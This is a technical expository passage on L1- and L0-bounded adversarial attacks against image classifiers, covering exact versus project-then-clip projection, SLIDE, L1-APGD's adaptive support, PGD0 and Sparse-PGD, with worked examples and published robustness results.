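The exact projection adds little to an attack's running time. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a small residual network, Croce and Hein measured about 27 seconds for 100 iterations of L1-APGD, their own L1 attack with exact projection. Their implementation of Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE attack, which projects onto the ball and then clips, took about 25 seconds.

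### How much of the budget project-then-clip loses

By Croce and Hein's Lemma 2.1, the exact projection is always at least as far from the original image, in L1 distance, as the result of project-then-clip. This follows from the formula for wᵢ. At the threshold for the ball alone, the uncapped entries sum to ε. Capping them can only lower the sum, so the threshold that brings the capped entries up to ε cannot be higher. Lowering the threshold never shrinks an entry, so the exact projection moves every coordinate at least as far as project-then-clip does. This result is slightly stronger than the lemma.

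The inequality can be strict only if the proposal lies outside the L1 ball and its projection onto the ball lies outside the image box. In that case, it is strict whenever the exact projection uses the full budget. It is also strict if the exact projection uses less but some coordinate of the proposed image has changed and still lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise the two methods can agree. With x = (0.9, 0.9), a radius of 1 and the proposal (2, 2), both give (0.1, 0.1), because neither coordinate can increase further without leaving the image box.

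Project-then-clip leaves every feasible image unchanged, so a short enough step can still land on any of them. But steps of the usual length overshoot, and the correction then pulls the image too far inwards. Croce and Hein's conclusion that project-then-clip keeps the attack from reaching part of the feasible set is therefore true only in a loose sense.

To see how often this happens, Croce and Hein simulated single steps. They drew random images with each coordinate uniform between 0 and 1, started from a feasible perturbed image, and added a step of L1 norm ε divided equally among k coordinates. Over 100 samples for each k, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the L1 ball, while project-then-clip ended far inside the ball when k was below about 50. SLIDE is in that range on CIFAR-10, where it changes 31 coordinates per step.

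A calculation shows why the support matters. Take a uniformly mid-grey image and a radius of 12. Every coordinate has room 0.5, so 24 coordinates at their limits use the whole budget. Now let a step of L1 norm 12 fall evenly on k unused coordinates:

| Coordinates in the step | Push on each | Threshold for the ball alone | Norm after project-then-clip | Norm after exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
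| 1 | 12 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.43 | 3.71 | 12 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.33 | 10 | 12 |
| 31 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 12 | 12 |

When the step changes one coordinate, project-then-clip subtracts 0.48 from each of the 24 old entries, leaving 0.02 in each, and then cuts the new entry from 11.52 to 0.5. The exact projection subtracts only 0.02 from each old entry. When the step changes 31 coordinates, no entry exceeds its room and the two methods agree. A random image has many coordinates with much less room than 0.5, which is why the gap between the methods in Croce and Hein's simulation extends to larger supports.

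The length of the step matters as much as its support. When one coordinate of the grey image is moved, a step of 12 leaves a norm of 0.98, while a step of 1 leaves 11.54. Croce and Hein simulated steps as long as the radius, which is also the initial step size of L1-APGD. But in their experiments they ran SLIDE with a step of 3.06, which moves each of its 31 coordinates by only about 0.1, so the simulation probably overstates how much budget SLIDE loses.

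### Effect on attack strength

Croce and Hein compared the two projections on two robust CIFAR-10 networks, one trained against L1 attacks and one against L2 attacks. They ran two older attacks, SLIDE and the L1 attack by Maini and colleagues, and two variants of L1-APGD. Each attack ran with both projections for 100 iterations on 1,000 test images. For each run they plotted the highest average loss so far and the robust accuracy. The exact projection gave a higher loss and a lower accuracy in almost all cases. It helped L1-APGD a lot but the older attacks only slightly, and the gap was clearest on the L2-trained network.

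This pattern fits the effect of step length, since L1-APGD starts with steps as long as the radius. It also means that replacing the projection in an existing attack may not make the attack much stronger, although a more aggressive attack can depend on the projection. The evidence consists of curves for two networks. Croce and Hein tested only projecting onto the ball and then clipping, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain with the reverse order.

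The image range caused a similar problem for Square Attack, a black-box attack that changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it helps. The original version places each perturbation on the surface of the norm ball and then clips the image. Croce and Hein report that this worked poorly under L1. Their version triples the candidate perturbation and applies the exact projection, which makes the perturbations sparser and the attack stronger.

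### The steepest step inside the feasible set

The rule that the best L1 step moves only one coordinate also ignores the image range. With the box included, the attacker's linear problem at the original image is

    maximize   g·v   subject to   ‖v‖₁ ≤ ε   and   x + v ∈ [0,1]^d

Each unit of budget used on coordinate i raises the linear approximation of the loss by |gᵢ|, until that coordinate reaches the limit of the image range in the direction that raises the loss. The best plan is to move the coordinate with the largest |gᵢ| to its limit, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. Only the last coordinate moved may stop short of its limit. No other plan does better, because shifting budget from a coordinate with a smaller |gᵢ| to one with a larger |gᵢ| that still has room increases the gain.

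Take g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1), x = (0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5) and a radius of 1. The first coordinate can rise by 0.1, the second can fall by 0.3, and the third can rise by 0.5. This leaves 0.1 of the budget for the fourth.

| Step | Gain in the linear approximation |
|---|---|
| Steepest coordinate only, then clip: (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.06 |
| Fill from the shallowest slope: (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 |
| Fill from the steepest slope: (0.1, −0.3, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.26 |

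Croce and Hein state this result as Proposition 2.2, but the printed ordering condition is reversed. It puts the coordinates in increasing order of |g|, which would fill the shallowest coordinates first, as in the middle row. The proof correctly uses decreasing order.

The number of coordinates in this step depends on how much room the steepest ones have. Croce and Hein calculate the average number for an image whose coordinates are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1. The room of a coordinate is then also uniform, whichever way its slope points, and averages 0.5. With a budget of 12, the last coordinate used usually has more room than the remaining budget needs, by 0.33 on average, so the total room of the coordinates used averages 12.33. Dividing by 0.5 gives an average of 24.67 coordinates, which agrees with the value that Croce and Hein compute from the exact distribution.

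Real images are not uniformly random, so 24.67 is only a guide to the order of magnitude when choosing a setting. The step changes 12 coordinates on an image with only black and white pixels, 24 on a mid-grey one, and 120 if the steepest coordinates are all at 0.9 and their slopes point upwards.

This result partly explains why attacks that move several coordinates per step do better than the one-coordinate attack. Even on a linear loss, the best L1 perturbation at radius 12 changes at least 12 coordinates. SLIDE moves 31 per step, which is close to the average number that the best perturbation changes for random images. The calculation assumes that the slopes stay constant over the whole step, so it doesn't show how many coordinates an attack on a curved loss should move.

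In later rounds, the same filling rule, applied to the current image instead of x, gives the best step of norm η within the image range. The resulting image may still lie outside the L1 ball, so the projection is still necessary.

### Coordinates already at 0 or 1

An L1 attack that changes one coordinate per step can stop making progress if the coordinate with the steepest slope is already at the edge of the image range. Suppose that this coordinate is at 1 and its slope is positive. The step pushes it above 1, and the clip returns it to 1. The image has not changed, so the next gradient is the same and the attack updates the same coordinate again. This repeats in every remaining step, even if other coordinates could still raise the loss.

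Project-then-clip can even shrink the perturbation. Let x = (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) with a radius of 1 and a current perturbation of (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and let the first coordinate have the steepest slope, pointing upwards. A step of 0.3 gives (0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Projecting onto the ball subtracts 0.1 from each non-zero entry, and clipping then sets the first entry to 0. The result is (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0), with a norm of 0.8 instead of 1. If the first coordinate stays the steepest, the norm continues to fall towards 0.7, where a step of 0.3 fits within the radius. The exact projection leaves the perturbation at (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which preserves the norm, but the attack still makes no progress.

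Masking prevents this stall. Before choosing coordinates, the attack sets the slope to zero wherever the current image z cannot move in the direction of the slope:

    blocked = (z ≥ 1 and g > 0) or (z ≤ 0 and g < 0)
    g = 0 wherever blocked

The test must use the current image, because the attack moves coordinates to the edge of the range. It must also account for the step's sign, because a coordinate at 1 can still move down. A small tolerance helps, because rounding can leave a coordinate at 0.9999999, which passes the test even though clipping will remove almost all of its step. A coordinate with little room left is a milder version of the same problem. With masking, it can still receive a full step, and clipping then removes most of it. The filling rule limits the coordinate's step to the room it has left.

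Blocked coordinates are common in L1 attacks. On handwritten digits, where most pixels start at exactly 0 or 1, about half the slopes may point out of the image range. On photographs, the attack itself creates blocked coordinates, because the best perturbation for a linear loss changes the coordinates with the steepest slopes and moves all but one of them to the edge of the range. If 24 of the 31 coordinates that an attack selects are already at the edge, only seven can move. Shirian and colleagues kept SLIDE's mask when they gave the attack the exact projection.

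Masking has a drawback once the attack has used its whole budget. Suppose three coordinates have room 0.5 each, the radius is 1, the perturbation is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the slopes are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. Without a mask, a step of 0.2 split over the two steepest coordinates leads to (0.6, 0.5, 0.1), which the exact projection maps to (0.5, 0.45, 0.05). The first coordinate stays at its limit because the step pushed it past 0.5, while the projection reduces the second, and the linear approximation of the loss rises by 0.01. With a mask, the whole step falls on the third coordinate. The projection then takes equal amounts from all three, giving (0.433, 0.433, 0.133), and the linear approximation doesn't change.

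An attack that moves one coordinate at a time still needs the mask, because a single blocked coordinate can otherwise stop all progress. An attack that moves many more coordinates than are blocked will usually move some that are free. Croce and Hein's published update for L1-APGD has no mask, but it starts by moving a fifth of all coordinates, or about 614 on CIFAR-10.

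## Choosing how many coordinates an L1 step moves

An L1 attack can move any number of coordinates per step, from one to the whole image. Three published attacks select the k coordinates with the largest gradient magnitudes and move each by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss:

    hᵢ = sign(gᵢ) for the k largest |gᵢ|, and 0 for the others
    u  = z + (η/k) · h

The step has an L1 norm of η whatever the value of k, so each selected coordinate moves by η/k. Setting k to 1 gives the textbook step, and setting it to d gives the sign step scaled down to L1 size. The attacks differ mainly in how they choose k, the update support. Papers often state it as a fraction of all coordinates and call it "sparsity", so a higher sparsity can confusingly mean a denser step. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 12, the choices are:

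| Attack | Coordinates per step | Step size | Change to each coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 5 to 20, at random | 1 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| SLIDE | 31 | 3.06 | 0.099 |
| L1-APGD, first step | 614 | 12 | 0.020 |
| L1-APGD, last steps | roughly 24 on average | 1.2 to 12 | 0.05 to 0.5 |

### Fixed and random supports

SLIDE, the attack by Tramèr and Boneh, moves every coordinate whose gradient magnitude is at or above a chosen percentile, which determines the number of coordinates moved, k. At the 99th percentile, it moves the top 1%, or 31 of 3,072 coordinates. The original step size was 2 at a radius of 2000/255, or 0.255 times the radius. Croce and Hein rescaled it to 3.06 for a radius of 12. Each selected coordinate then moves by about 25 grey levels, and an attack that starts from the original image can reach the L1 limit in its fourth step.

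Because SLIDE fixes the fraction of coordinates it moves, k grows with the size of the image. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and 1% of them is 1,505. When Croce and Hein tuned the fraction for ImageNet at a radius of 60, they chose 0.1%, or about 151 coordinates. That is 2.5 times the radius, close to the ratio of 2.6 for 31 coordinates on CIFAR-10. The best step for a linear loss changes roughly twice as many coordinates as the radius, regardless of image size, so it seems sensible to scale k with the radius rather than with d. However, two coarse searches are weak evidence for the exact ratio.

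Code that masks blocked coordinates only after selecting the top k can distort the step. If 24 of 31 selected coordinates are masked and the code divides the full step among the other seven, each moves by 0.44 instead of 0.1.

Maini and colleagues draw k at random from the integers 5 to 20. On MNIST, they use a step size of 0.8 at a radius of 10. They report that randomizing k reduces gradient masking, in which a network's gradients fail to lead attacks to nearby adversarial examples, but they give no figures for a fixed k. Tramèr and Boneh also randomize the number of coordinates, but only in training, because a fixed percentile led to overfitting there. They draw the percentile between 80 and 99.5, which corresponds to 614 down to 15 coordinates on CIFAR-10.

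The two attacks also handle the image range differently. SLIDE skips only coordinates that cannot move at all in the step's direction, whereas Maini and colleagues allow only moves that keep the image in range. Read literally, their rule would not raise a coordinate at 0.9 when k is 5 and each move is 0.2, but could raise it when k is 20 and each move is 0.05. SLIDE could select that coordinate in either case, and clipping would remove anything above 1.

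A large fixed k makes it hard to concentrate the budget on a few coordinates. If a step selects the same k coordinates that already hold the whole budget, the projection cancels the step, just as it cancels the scaled sign step, unless some of those coordinates are near the edge of the image range. The attack has to select fewer of these coordinates to shift budget from the weaker ones to the stronger ones.

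### SLIDE with five different supports

Croce and Hein ran SLIDE with five fractions on twelve CIFAR-10 networks, using one run of 100 steps at a radius of 12. The table gives the robust accuracy for three of the networks and how many of the twelve each fraction attacked most strongly. The changes per coordinate assume that they kept the step size at 3.06.

| Fraction | Coordinates per step | Change to each | L1-trained network | L2-trained network | L-infinity-trained network | Strongest on |
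|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 | 1.02 | 74.5% | 47.0% | 41.4% | 1 |
| 0.003 | 9 | 0.34 | 70.1% | 37.6% | 29.9% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 31 | 0.099 | 66.6% | 32.3% | 19.7% | 8 |
| 0.03 | 92 | 0.033 | 64.4% | 45.2% | 24.2% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 307 | 0.010 | 65.7% | 65.2% | 64.4% | 0 |

The default of 31 coordinates is the best single choice, though some networks favour other values. Moving 92 coordinates worked better on three networks, all of whose training included L1 perturbations. Moving 3 worked best on one network, but that network's defence makes gradients uninformative, and a black-box attack did better on it than any gradient attack, so the result is little help in choosing the number of coordinates.

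A poor choice of the number of coordinates can make a weak network look robust. On the L-infinity-trained network in the table, accuracy under SLIDE is 64.4% with 307 coordinates but 19.7% with 31. With 307, each coordinate moves by only 2.5 grey levels per step. If the attack keeps selecting the same 307 coordinates, the average change per coordinate is 0.039, and further steps do little to concentrate the budget. The choice matters much less on the L1-trained network, where accuracy varies by only 2.2 points between 31 and 307 coordinates.

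If the step size stayed fixed in the sweep, increasing k also shrank the move per coordinate. A larger step might have made the denser versions stronger.

### L1-APGD line by line

L1-APGD, the attack by Croce and Hein, starts with a large k and revises it during the run. The single-radius version works as follows:

    z = starting image;  best = z;  k = 0.2 · d;  η = ε
    repeat N times:
        at every m-th round, where m = 0.04 · N rounded up:
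            k_old = k
            k = (number of coordinates in which best differs from x) / 1.5
            if k ≥ 0.95 · k_old:  η = max(η/1.5, ε/10)
            otherwise:            η = ε and z = best
        g = gradient of the loss at z
        h = sign(g) on the k coordinates with the largest |gᵢ|, 0 elsewhere
        z = exact projection of z + (η/k) · h
        if the loss at z exceeds the loss at best:  best = z
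    return best

On CIFAR-10, the first step spreads an L1 norm of 12 over 614 coordinates, which changes each by 0.0195, or about 5/255. Starting from the original image, this step uses the whole budget unless some of the selected coordinates are too close to the edge of the image range.

In a run of 100 rounds, a checkpoint comes every four rounds. At each checkpoint, the attack takes the highest-loss image so far and counts the coordinates that differ from the original. Each later step moves that count divided by 1.5, until the next checkpoint updates it. The count can fall because the soft threshold sets small entries of the perturbation to exactly zero.

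Suppose k was 280, the step size is 12, and the best perturbation changes 300 coordinates by 0.04 each. The new k is 300/1.5 = 200, which is 71% of the old value. The support is still falling, so the step size stays at 12 and the attack continues from the best image. The next step adds 12/200 = 0.06 to each of the 200 steepest coordinates. If these are all among the 300 and have enough room, the L1 norm rises to 24, and the projection subtracts 0.04 from each of the 300 entries. The 200 selected coordinates end at 0.06, and the other 100 return to zero.

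If this step raises the loss and the attack finds nothing better before the next checkpoint, k becomes 133. If no step raises the loss, the best image still differs from the original in 300 coordinates, so k remains 200 and the step size drops to 8. Applied to the same perturbation, this smaller step would shift less of the budget, leaving the 200 selected coordinates at 0.053 and the other 100 at 0.013.

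The loss therefore affects the step size only through the best image. When an interval passes without a better image, the count stays the same and the step size shrinks by a factor of 1.5. The first checkpoint is an exception because the starting k of 614 does not come from a count. Six reductions in a row bring the step size from 12 to its minimum of 1.2. When k falls by more than 5%, the step size returns to 12. Croce and Hein argue that large steps are useful again at that point because sparser updates can reach parts of the feasible set that denser ones do not.

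If the support shrank to two thirds of its previous size at every checkpoint, k would fall from 614 to 409, 273, 182, 121, 81, 54, 36 and 24 over eight checkpoints, which take 32 of the 100 rounds. With k at 24, the best perturbation would change about 36 coordinates. Croce and Hein found that the average k towards the end of a run was on the order of twice the radius, although the rule does not set this value and it varied between networks.

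An implementation needs to keep k at 1 or more, because the count, and therefore k, is zero if no step has improved on the original image by the first checkpoint. The printed listing applies the new k immediately but the new step size one round later, which looks like an indexing mistake.

### Why it starts with so many coordinates

On a random image at this radius, the best step for a linear loss changes only about 25 coordinates (about twice the radius), but L1-APGD starts with almost 25 times as many. Croce and Hein explain that an attack normally has a limited number of iterations and would progress slowly if each step changed so few coordinates. L1-APGD therefore changes many coordinates per step early on, and fewer later to refine the result.

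The error of the linear approximation is another reason. The table compares steps of L1 norm 12 on CIFAR-10, assuming the gradient entries behave like independent Gaussian draws and ignoring the image range.

| Coordinates moved | Change to each | L2 length of the step | Average slope, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 3.7 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 614 | 0.020 | 0.48 | 1.8 |
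| 3,072 | 0.0039 | 0.22 | 0.8 |

The step over 614 coordinates has 59% of the linear gain of the step over 25, because it includes coordinates with shallower slopes. But it is only a fifth as long in L2 distance. For a smooth loss, the error of the linear approximation grows roughly with the square of this length, so it is about 25 times smaller for the step over 614. The step over 25 moves each coordinate by 0.48, about half of its range, and the slope measured at the start may no longer apply after a move that large.

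In a simple model, every coordinate's slope falls at the same constant rate as the coordinate moves, and the coordinates do not affect each other. The step over 614 coordinates then raises the loss more than the step over 25 if the slope falls by one standard deviation within a move of about 0.2. If the slope falls more slowly, the step over 25 is better. Real networks violate both assumptions, so the 0.2 figure is only a rough guide.

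The starting value is a fixed fraction of the image, like SLIDE's k, but the checkpoints make the choice less important. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, L1-APGD starts with about 30,100 coordinates. Reducing that to 120, twice the radius of 60, takes at least 14 checkpoints, compared with eight on CIFAR-10. A run of 100 rounds has enough checkpoints for this. In ten-step runs for adversarial training, where there is less time to reduce k, Croce and Hein start with 5% of the coordinates, or 154 on CIFAR-10.

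### Searching larger balls first

The multi-radius version divides the iterations into three phases. In a run of 100 iterations at radius 12, L1-APGD first searches within a radius of 36 for 30 iterations, then within 24 for another 30, and finally within 12 for the last 40. All three searches stay within the image range. At each change of phase, the attack projects its result onto the smaller feasible set and continues from there.

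Croce and Hein reason that the images with the highest loss probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the feasible set, such as edges, where only a few coordinates have changed. An attack may need many iterations to find them. The same images lie inside the larger L1 balls, so the budget restricts the attack less as it approaches them.

The projection between phases also makes the perturbation sparser. For example, if four coordinates start at 0, the search at radius 2 might end with the perturbation (0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2). Projecting it onto the set with radius 1 subtracts 0.267 from each entry and replaces the negative result with 0, which gives (0.633, 0.333, 0.033, 0). The two largest entries keep more than half their size, and the fourth coordinate returns to its original value.

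Images from the first 60 rounds can exceed the real limit. Code that stops at the first wrong label, or keeps the image with the highest loss from the whole run, would therefore count images over the limit as successes. The result can only come from the last 40 rounds, which is why Croce and Hein plot the attack's progress from round 60.

### What each part contributes

With one run of 100 iterations, the multi-radius version of L1-APGD beat the best of the five SLIDE settings on 11 of the 12 networks, all except the one with uninformative gradients. The gap was 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points on the four networks trained with L1 perturbations and 4.9 to 11.7 points on the other seven.

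Choosing a better fixed k for each network would close little of this gap. Apart from that exception, the best of the five values improved on SLIDE's default by at most 2.2 points, and on eight networks the default was already the best. But each run in the sweep uses one k for all images and all rounds, whereas L1-APGD adapts k to each image during the run. Croce and Hein do not report how well SLIDE does with the best of the five values chosen separately for each image.

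The exact projection alone doesn't explain L1-APGD's advantage either. In Croce and Hein's comparison of the two projections, the single-radius version still beat the older attacks when all of them used the exact projection. The multi-radius version did even better, overtaking the other attacks within a few rounds at the final radius.

No comparison in the paper separates the effect of the adaptive k from that of the step size. The two always change together at checkpoints, and when k falls, the attack also returns to its best image so far. L1-APGD also starts with a step almost four times as long as SLIDE's. Isolating the effect of the adaptive k would require running L1-APGD with a fixed k and its usual step sizes, and SLIDE with L1-APGD's schedule for k.

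The effect of restarts is easier to measure. A restart repeats the attack from another random starting point, and an image counts as robust only if every run fails. The figures below cover the three networks in the SLIDE table, using 100 iterations per run and the multi-radius version of L1-APGD.

| Attack | L1-trained network | L2-trained network | L-infinity-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE, one run | 66.6% | 32.3% | 19.7% |
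| SLIDE, best of five supports, one run | 64.4% | 32.3% | 19.7% |
| SLIDE, ten runs | 65.9% | 28.1% | 13.6% |
| L1-APGD, one run | 61.3% | 27.1% | 13.1% |
| L1-APGD, five runs | 60.8% | 25.5% | 9.9% |

Ten runs of SLIDE were weaker than one run of L1-APGD on 11 of the 12 networks, despite using ten times as many iterations. The differences ranged from 0.4 to 4.6 points, the smallest of which amounts to four of the 1,000 test images. Restarts helped SLIDE most on networks not trained on L1 perturbations, where they lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.3 points or more. On those networks, an attacker can therefore make up for much of L1-APGD's single-run advantage with more computation. On the L1-trained network, restarts hardly helped SLIDE, and most of the gap remained.

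Shorter runs support the same conclusion. Croce and Hein ran single-radius L1-APGD for 10, 25, 50 and 100 iterations on the L1-trained and L2-trained networks. With 25 iterations, it reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy than either older attack with 100. The older attacks stopped improving early, so more iterations with the same settings would probably not have helped them much.

L1-APGD can make good use of a short run because its schedule depends on the number of iterations. A 25-iteration run has a checkpoint at every iteration and a 100-iteration run has one every four, so both have the same number of chances to reduce k. The longer run improves more slowly at first but ends with a higher loss. An implementer should therefore set the iteration count in advance to the number that will actually be run. If a 100-iteration run were stopped after 25 iterations, k could change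 at most six times.

### Later step rules

L1-APGD and SLIDE are both still in use. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) chose L1-APGD for the L1 case in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, a study of attacks with p between 1 and 2, and Shirian and colleagues used SLIDE. Under an L0 limit, *Sparse-PGD* (2024) uses gradient ascent to learn which coordinates to change, instead of ranking them again in each round.

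For p above 1, Duhme and colleagues use a Frank-Wolfe attack that needs no k. Boreiko and colleagues introduced it under the name Auto-Frank-Wolfe. Unlike the L1 version that Tramèr and Boneh tested, it takes the image range into account when it chooses the point to move towards. With a multiplier μ for the norm limit, setting the derivative for each coordinate to zero gives a perturbation with magnitudes

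    min( rᵢ, (|gᵢ| / (pμ))^(1/(p−1)) )

where rᵢ is the room of coordinate i in the direction of its slope. If the norm limit restricts the perturbation, μ is the value that brings its norm to ε.

As p approaches 1, this rule approaches the one that fills coordinates in order of slope, steepest first. At p = 1.01, the exponent is 100, so before the cap, a coordinate whose slope is 10% shallower than another's gets less than 0.003% of the other's change. Almost every coordinate therefore either reaches the edge of the image range or barely moves, and the gradient and the available room determine how many move. Duhme and colleagues use p = 1.01 in place of L1 in this attack because smaller values made the calculation numerically unstable.

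## Limiting the number of changed pixels instead of the L1 norm

Some threats limit how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, give as examples failed pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator and dirt on a windshield. An L0 limit suits these cases because it only counts the changed pixels. Turning a black pixel white counts the same as brightening it by one grey level.

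An L1 limit does not guarantee that an attack changes few coordinates, and the number it changes depends partly on the optimizer. Duhme and colleagues found that L1-APGD changed more coordinates than their Frank-Wolfe attack at p = 1.01 on most models.

Finding the fewest changes that fool a network is NP-hard, so Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) minimize the L1 norm instead. They first tried an existing L1 method that ignores the valid range of image values. It fooled an ImageNet network on almost 100% of images by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but clipping the results to the valid range cut the rate to 13%. Clipping during the iterations did not help. Their own attack, *SparseFool*, moves one coordinate at a time and skips those that have reached the edge of the range.

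Unlike the L1 ball, the L0 set is also not convex. With one change allowed, the perturbations (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) are both valid, but their midpoint, (0.4, 0.4), is not. To go from one to the other without breaking the limit, an attack must either jump or pass through the original image.

### Pixels and colour channels

A limit of k can mean k pixels or k coordinates. Croce and Hein and *Sparse-PGD* count a pixel once if any of its channels changes, so a limit of 20 pixels allows up to 60 changed coordinates in an RGB image. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) counts every coordinate separately.

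Changing k coordinates affects at most k pixels, and changing k pixels affects at most 3k coordinates. The true robust accuracy at 24 coordinates is therefore no lower than at 24 pixels and no higher than at 8 pixels. If a paper gives only "k = 24" without saying whether k counts pixels or coordinates, the limit is uncertain by a factor of three.

### The nearest image with k changes

Let u be the proposed image. The projection solves

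    minimize   Σ(zᵢ − uᵢ)²   subject to   0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1   and   zᵢ ≠ xᵢ for at most k coordinates

A coordinate that returns to its original value xᵢ adds (uᵢ − xᵢ)² to the squared distance. If it may change, its best value is cᵢ = clip(uᵢ, 0, 1), which adds only (uᵢ − cᵢ)². Keeping the change therefore reduces the squared distance by

    φᵢ = (uᵢ − xᵢ)² − (uᵢ − cᵢ)²

The reductions for different coordinates add up, so the projection keeps the k coordinates with the largest φᵢ, at their clipped values, and resets the others to their original values. Unlike the soft threshold for L1, it does not shrink the changes it keeps.

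These need not be the k largest proposed changes. Take x = (0.9, 0.5), a proposed perturbation of (0.6, 0.4) and k = 1. The first coordinate can rise by only 0.1:

| Coordinate kept | Perturbation | φ | Squared distance from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.1, 0) | 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Second | (0, 0.4) | 0.16 − 0 = 0.16 | 0.36 |

Ranking by the size of the clipped changes is wrong too. If the first proposed change were 1.5, its φ would be 2.25 − 1.96 = 0.29, and the projection would keep it even though the pixel can rise by only 0.1.

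That preference makes sense for long steps. If a step from the original image pushes a coordinate with room rᵢ far out of range, φᵢ is close to 2rᵢ times the proposed change. When the proposed changes are proportional to the gradient, φᵢ therefore ranks these coordinates by rᵢ|gᵢ|, which is how much the linear approximation of the loss rises when a coordinate moves to the edge of its range. Choosing the k coordinates with the largest products gives the best L0 step on a linear loss.

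For a pixel limit, the code sums φ over each pixel's three channels before ranking the pixels. Suppose one pixel has proposed changes of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and another has (0.5, 0, 0), all within range. Their totals are 0.27 and 0.25, so a limit of one pixel keeps the first pixel, while a limit of one coordinate keeps the 0.5 change in the second.

### PGD with the L0 projection

Croce and Hein's attack, PGD₀, combines this projection with a gradient step of fixed L1 size:

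    u = z + η · g/‖g‖₁
    z = nearest valid image to u with at most k changed pixels

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used ten rounds with a step size of η = 30000/255, or about 118. This averages only 0.038 per coordinate because each step changes the whole image before the projection discards most of the changes.

The drawback is that a discarded coordinate starts from zero again in the next round, while the coordinates in use keep their earlier changes. Suppose both coordinates start at 0.5, one may change, and the loss rises by 0.6δ₁ − 0.8δ₁² + 0.5δ₂. With η = 0.2:

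| Round | Gradient | Proposed perturbation | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.600, 0.5) | (0.109, 0.091) | (0.109, 0) |
| 2 | (0.425, 0.5) | (0.201, 0.108) | (0.201, 0) |
| 3 | (0.278, 0.5) | (0.273, 0.128) | (0.273, 0) |

The first coordinate approaches 0.375, the value at which it raises the loss the most, by 0.1125. Moving the second coordinate by 0.5 would raise the loss by 0.25, but its proposed change never exceeds 0.2, so it never replaces the first. With a step size of 0.4, it does so in the fourth round.

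Croce and Hein tested PGD₀ with 20 rounds and ten restarts. On MNIST, it was the strongest of the attacks they compared at limits of four pixels or more. On CIFAR-10, it was nearly as strong as CornerSearch, their black-box attack that tries extreme colours at single pixels and combines the most effective ones. PGD₀ took 0.19 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for one value of k, compared with 3.6 seconds for CornerSearch. On larger photographs, with 100 of 50,176 pixels allowed to change, PGD₀ succeeded on only 39.3% of the images, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch.

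### Separating the size of a change from its position

Sparse-PGD stores the size and the position of the changes separately. Every coordinate has a proposed change p, and every pixel has a score s. The mask m is 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and 0 elsewhere, and the perturbation is p · m. Each round computes the gradient g of the loss at x + p · m and then updates

    p = clip(x + p + α · sign(gₚ), 0, 1) − x
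    s = s + β · gₛ/‖gₛ‖₂

With the positions fixed, only the image range limits p, so the attack can use the L-infinity recipe of signs and clipping.

The scores are harder to update. A small change in a score usually leaves the same k pixels on top, so the derivative of the mask is zero almost everywhere. Sparse-PGD ignores the selection when it computes this gradient. It uses the derivative of a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1:

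    gₛ = g · p · sigmoid′(s), summed over the pixel's channels

The product g · p estimates how much the loss would rise if the pixel joined the mask. In the two-coordinate example, the first coordinate's product is close to zero once that coordinate is near its peak. If p is 0.5 for the second coordinate, its product is 0.25, and its score rises every round until the second coordinate replaces the first. PGD₀ loses this information because it resets unused coordinates after each step.

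The attack has two versions of gₚ. The projected version, g · m, updates p only for pixels in the mask. The unprojected version multiplies g by sigmoid(s) instead. Because the sigmoid is always positive and the update in the published algorithm uses only the sign, the unprojected version takes a sign step on every coordinate. If p for the second coordinate had started at −0.3, the projected version would leave it there and the coordinate's score would fall, while the unprojected version would make p positive. *Sparse-PGD* describes the projected version as better at refining a choice of pixels and the unprojected one as better at exploring others. The attack also draws new random scores if the mask stays the same for three rounds without success.

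The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 pixels allowed to change. Sparse-RS is a black-box attack based on random search. Sparse-AutoAttack combines Sparse-RS with both versions of Sparse-PGD, running each for 10,000 iterations, and counts an image as robust only if all three attacks fail.

| Training of the network | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
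|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 21.4% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| L2 | 17.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| L1, with L1-APGD | 39.8% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| L0, with PGD₀ | 61.1% | 27.3% | 37.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| L0, with Sparse-PGD | 86.1% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Sparse-PGD is much stronger than PGD₀ on the first four networks. The network trained with PGD₀ appears robust to PGD₀ but has almost no robustness to random search. Even for the network trained with Sparse-PGD, the gradient attacks overstate robust accuracy by at least 20 points. *Sparse-PGD* attributes such gaps to the non-convex limit, because the projection often turns an update far from the gradient direction.

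One of the paper's results contradicts its claim that Sparse-PGD always performs best among the white-box attacks. On an L0-trained network for a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an earlier Frank-Wolfe attack called SAIF reduced accuracy to 69.0%, while Sparse-PGD reduced it to 77.8% at best.

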